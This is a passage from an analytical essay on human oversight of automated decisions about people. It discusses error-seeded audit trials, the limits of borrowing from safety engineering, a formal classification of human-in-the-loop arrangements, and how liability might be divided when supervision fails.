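A basic trial costs less than one might expect. Suppose the benefits office wants to know what share of wrong recommendations its officers catch, to within ten percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level. It would need about 96 errors (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.1²) if officers catch half of them, the rate that requires the largest sample. The office would plant these errors among 1,920 closed files whose right answers it already knows, so that errors are as rare as in normal work, at one in twenty. At eighty files a day, reviewing them would take one officer 24 days, or twenty officers just over a day. The true number would be higher because each officer's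 answers tend to resemble one another, and preparing the files would take most of the effort. A small town could not manage this alone, but towns that use the same software could share a trial.

The objection about delay is harder to answer, because the old process goes on making mistakes while an agency tests a system and seeks approval. A software update could also make the test results out of date, and few legislatures would want to vote on every update. An agency could reduce these problems by asking the public to approve the system's purpose and standard of performance, then retesting on its own after major changes, but this would give up some of the democratic control Green wants.

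The best objection is that an agency deciding whether to buy software needs to know how its staff do without it, as well as whether oversight works. Green and Chen's volunteers failed as overseers when judged against the risk score alone, but they did better with the score than without it, so a rule that blocked the arrangement could have led to worse predictions. A trial should therefore test staff alone, software alone, and staff with software. This is close to Jones's sixth principle and fits Green's first stage, where the agency has to justify using the algorithm.

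### Does safety engineering carry over to decisions about people?

Crootof and colleagues warn that their three examples all come from fields where failures injure or kill, and where expert agencies can justify heavy, expensive regulation. Applying the same methods to benefits, credit and hiring requires several assumptions, some more plausible than others.

Human-factors findings about pilots and operators apply to people who supervise casework software only if both groups fail in roughly the same ways. The evidence that they do is good for automation bias and weaker for the vigilance decrement.

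Regulators would also have many more workplaces to oversee than a nuclear regulator, which can examine each control room because there are few of them. California alone expects more than 5,000 businesses to follow its rules on automated decisions, and no agency could study the reviewers at each one. Regulators could instead follow the approach used for medical devices, where the maker tests the product once with representative users. That test would not cover workload, which each employer sets, so a regulator would still need to inspect a sample of workplaces.

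Another assumption is that everyone can recognise a failure. Nobody disputes that a melted reactor core is bad, but people do dispute who deserves bail, or which of two applicants is the better manager. Crootof and colleagues ask how a regulator would measure an overseer's effect on fundamental rights, and why one overseer's idea of fairness should settle a contested question. The contrast with reactors is easy to overstate, though, since designers had not properly foreseen either the misleading water level at Three Mile Island or the pilots' response to MCAS.

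Audits with seeded cases, which contain planted errors, answer part of this, because many mistakes involve no dispute about values, such as when software reads a part-time job as unemployment. Seeded cases can't show whether a judge should be lenient with a 19-year-old. Reviewers may also learn to look for the kinds of error that auditors plant, and the agency may then publish a high detection rate that covers only the easy part of the job.

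The regimes also seem to differ in feedback. A plant responds to its operator within minutes, while a wrongful refusal may come to light a year later or never. But serious reactor accidents are too rare for operators to learn from their own, so they train in simulators. Seeded cases would give office staff similar experience. Hiring is harder because an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Interviewing a few of them at random would at least show whether the software rejects people recruiters would want.

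Reviewers also differ in what they stand to lose from a bad decision. A pilot is in the same crash as the passengers, but an officer loses nothing when a claimant does. Sometimes the reviewer has a reason to follow the algorithm even when it is wrong. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing controlled drugs such as opioids. The company behind it says that its score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Researchers worry that the tool flags cancer patients as addicts shopping for drugs. A better display would not remove the doctor's conflict of interest. Safety engineers do study conflicts between goals, but the state created this one and would have to remove it.

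The most fundamental difference between the regimes is their purpose, since review of decisions about people may serve dignity or accountability as well as accuracy. People appear to value human involvement for its own sake. A 2021 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, cited by Crootof and colleagues, found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more to them. That finding also gives organisations a reason to include a powerless reviewer just for appearances.

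Human factors methods can show whether a reviewer is able to consider someone's case properly, but not whether dignity should take priority over accuracy. A government that wants reviewers for the sake of dignity may reasonably accept some loss of accuracy, but it should say so and stop presenting the same reviewers as protection against faulty software.

### Who answers when supervision fails

Accountability is of little use unless the person held to account could have changed the result. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify oversight arrangements by exactly that. They borrow from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute, and treat the person as an "oracle", an outside source that a program can question:

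- In **trivial monitoring**, the person can stop the program but has no other influence on its result. A route planner offers one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it.
- In **endpoint action**, the program asks one question that matters, and the answer is the result. The planner offers several routes, and the driver picks one. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- In **involved interaction**, the program can ask any number of questions and continues its work after each answer. The driver and the planner settle the departure time, the stops and the type of road together. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

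A question to the benefits officer counts only if the answer can change the result. This condition is fully met when the officer can replace a refusal with a grant, but not when the software records the officer's objection and issues the refusal anyway.

The classification describes what a person could change, not what they would manage in practice. Twenty fixed yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (over a million) options, but a person could only use the questions. The categories can also be awkward to apply. Chiodo and colleagues class the Uber test car in Tempe as trivial monitoring, although its operator could brake and steer, which is more than stopping a program.

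In their reading, the GDPR and the AI Act rule out trivial monitoring but cover too little of what happens before the final decision. They recommend involved interaction where possible, because each question reveals something about what the system is doing. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not test whether people who answer more questions catch more errors.

More human involvement can make legal responsibility harder to assign. When one person approves one output, a court can see what that person did. After thirty exchanges between the person and the software, it may be unable to tell whose contribution caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it unavoidable, which seems too strong. If the software is deterministic and keeps a full log, an investigator can rerun it with one answer changed and see whether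 a refusal becomes a grant. This method fails when the changed answer leads to new questions that the officer never faced, so the problem is real for long exchanges but smaller than they suggest for short ones.

They look to British asbestos cases for a way to handle harm that nobody can trace to one party. Workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could tell which exposure had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. Courts could similarly divide liability between a software provider, a deployer and an overseer, although influence over a decision can't be counted the way years of exposure can. The same year, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover full damages from any one responsible employer. A refused applicant would probably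 prefer Parliament's rule, because they wouldn't have to sue every company involved.

Chiodo and colleagues oppose holding the overseer solely liable under any of the three arrangements, except perhaps for malice or serious negligence. An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's digest adds that, because of the out-of-the-loop problem, the law can't rely on a person to step in at the moment the system fails.

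Legislators can settle some of this in advance, as Britain has done by protecting the user-in-charge of a self-driving car from prosecution for how the car drives. In the United States, according to JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), a court could still hold the person in a Level 3 car liable for the automation's failures, whatever the manufacturer had promised. The European Union planned a directive on liability for AI but withdrew the proposal, according to AIhub. The AI Act tells providers and deployers how to arrange oversight, but most questions about compensating victims therefore fall to other laws.
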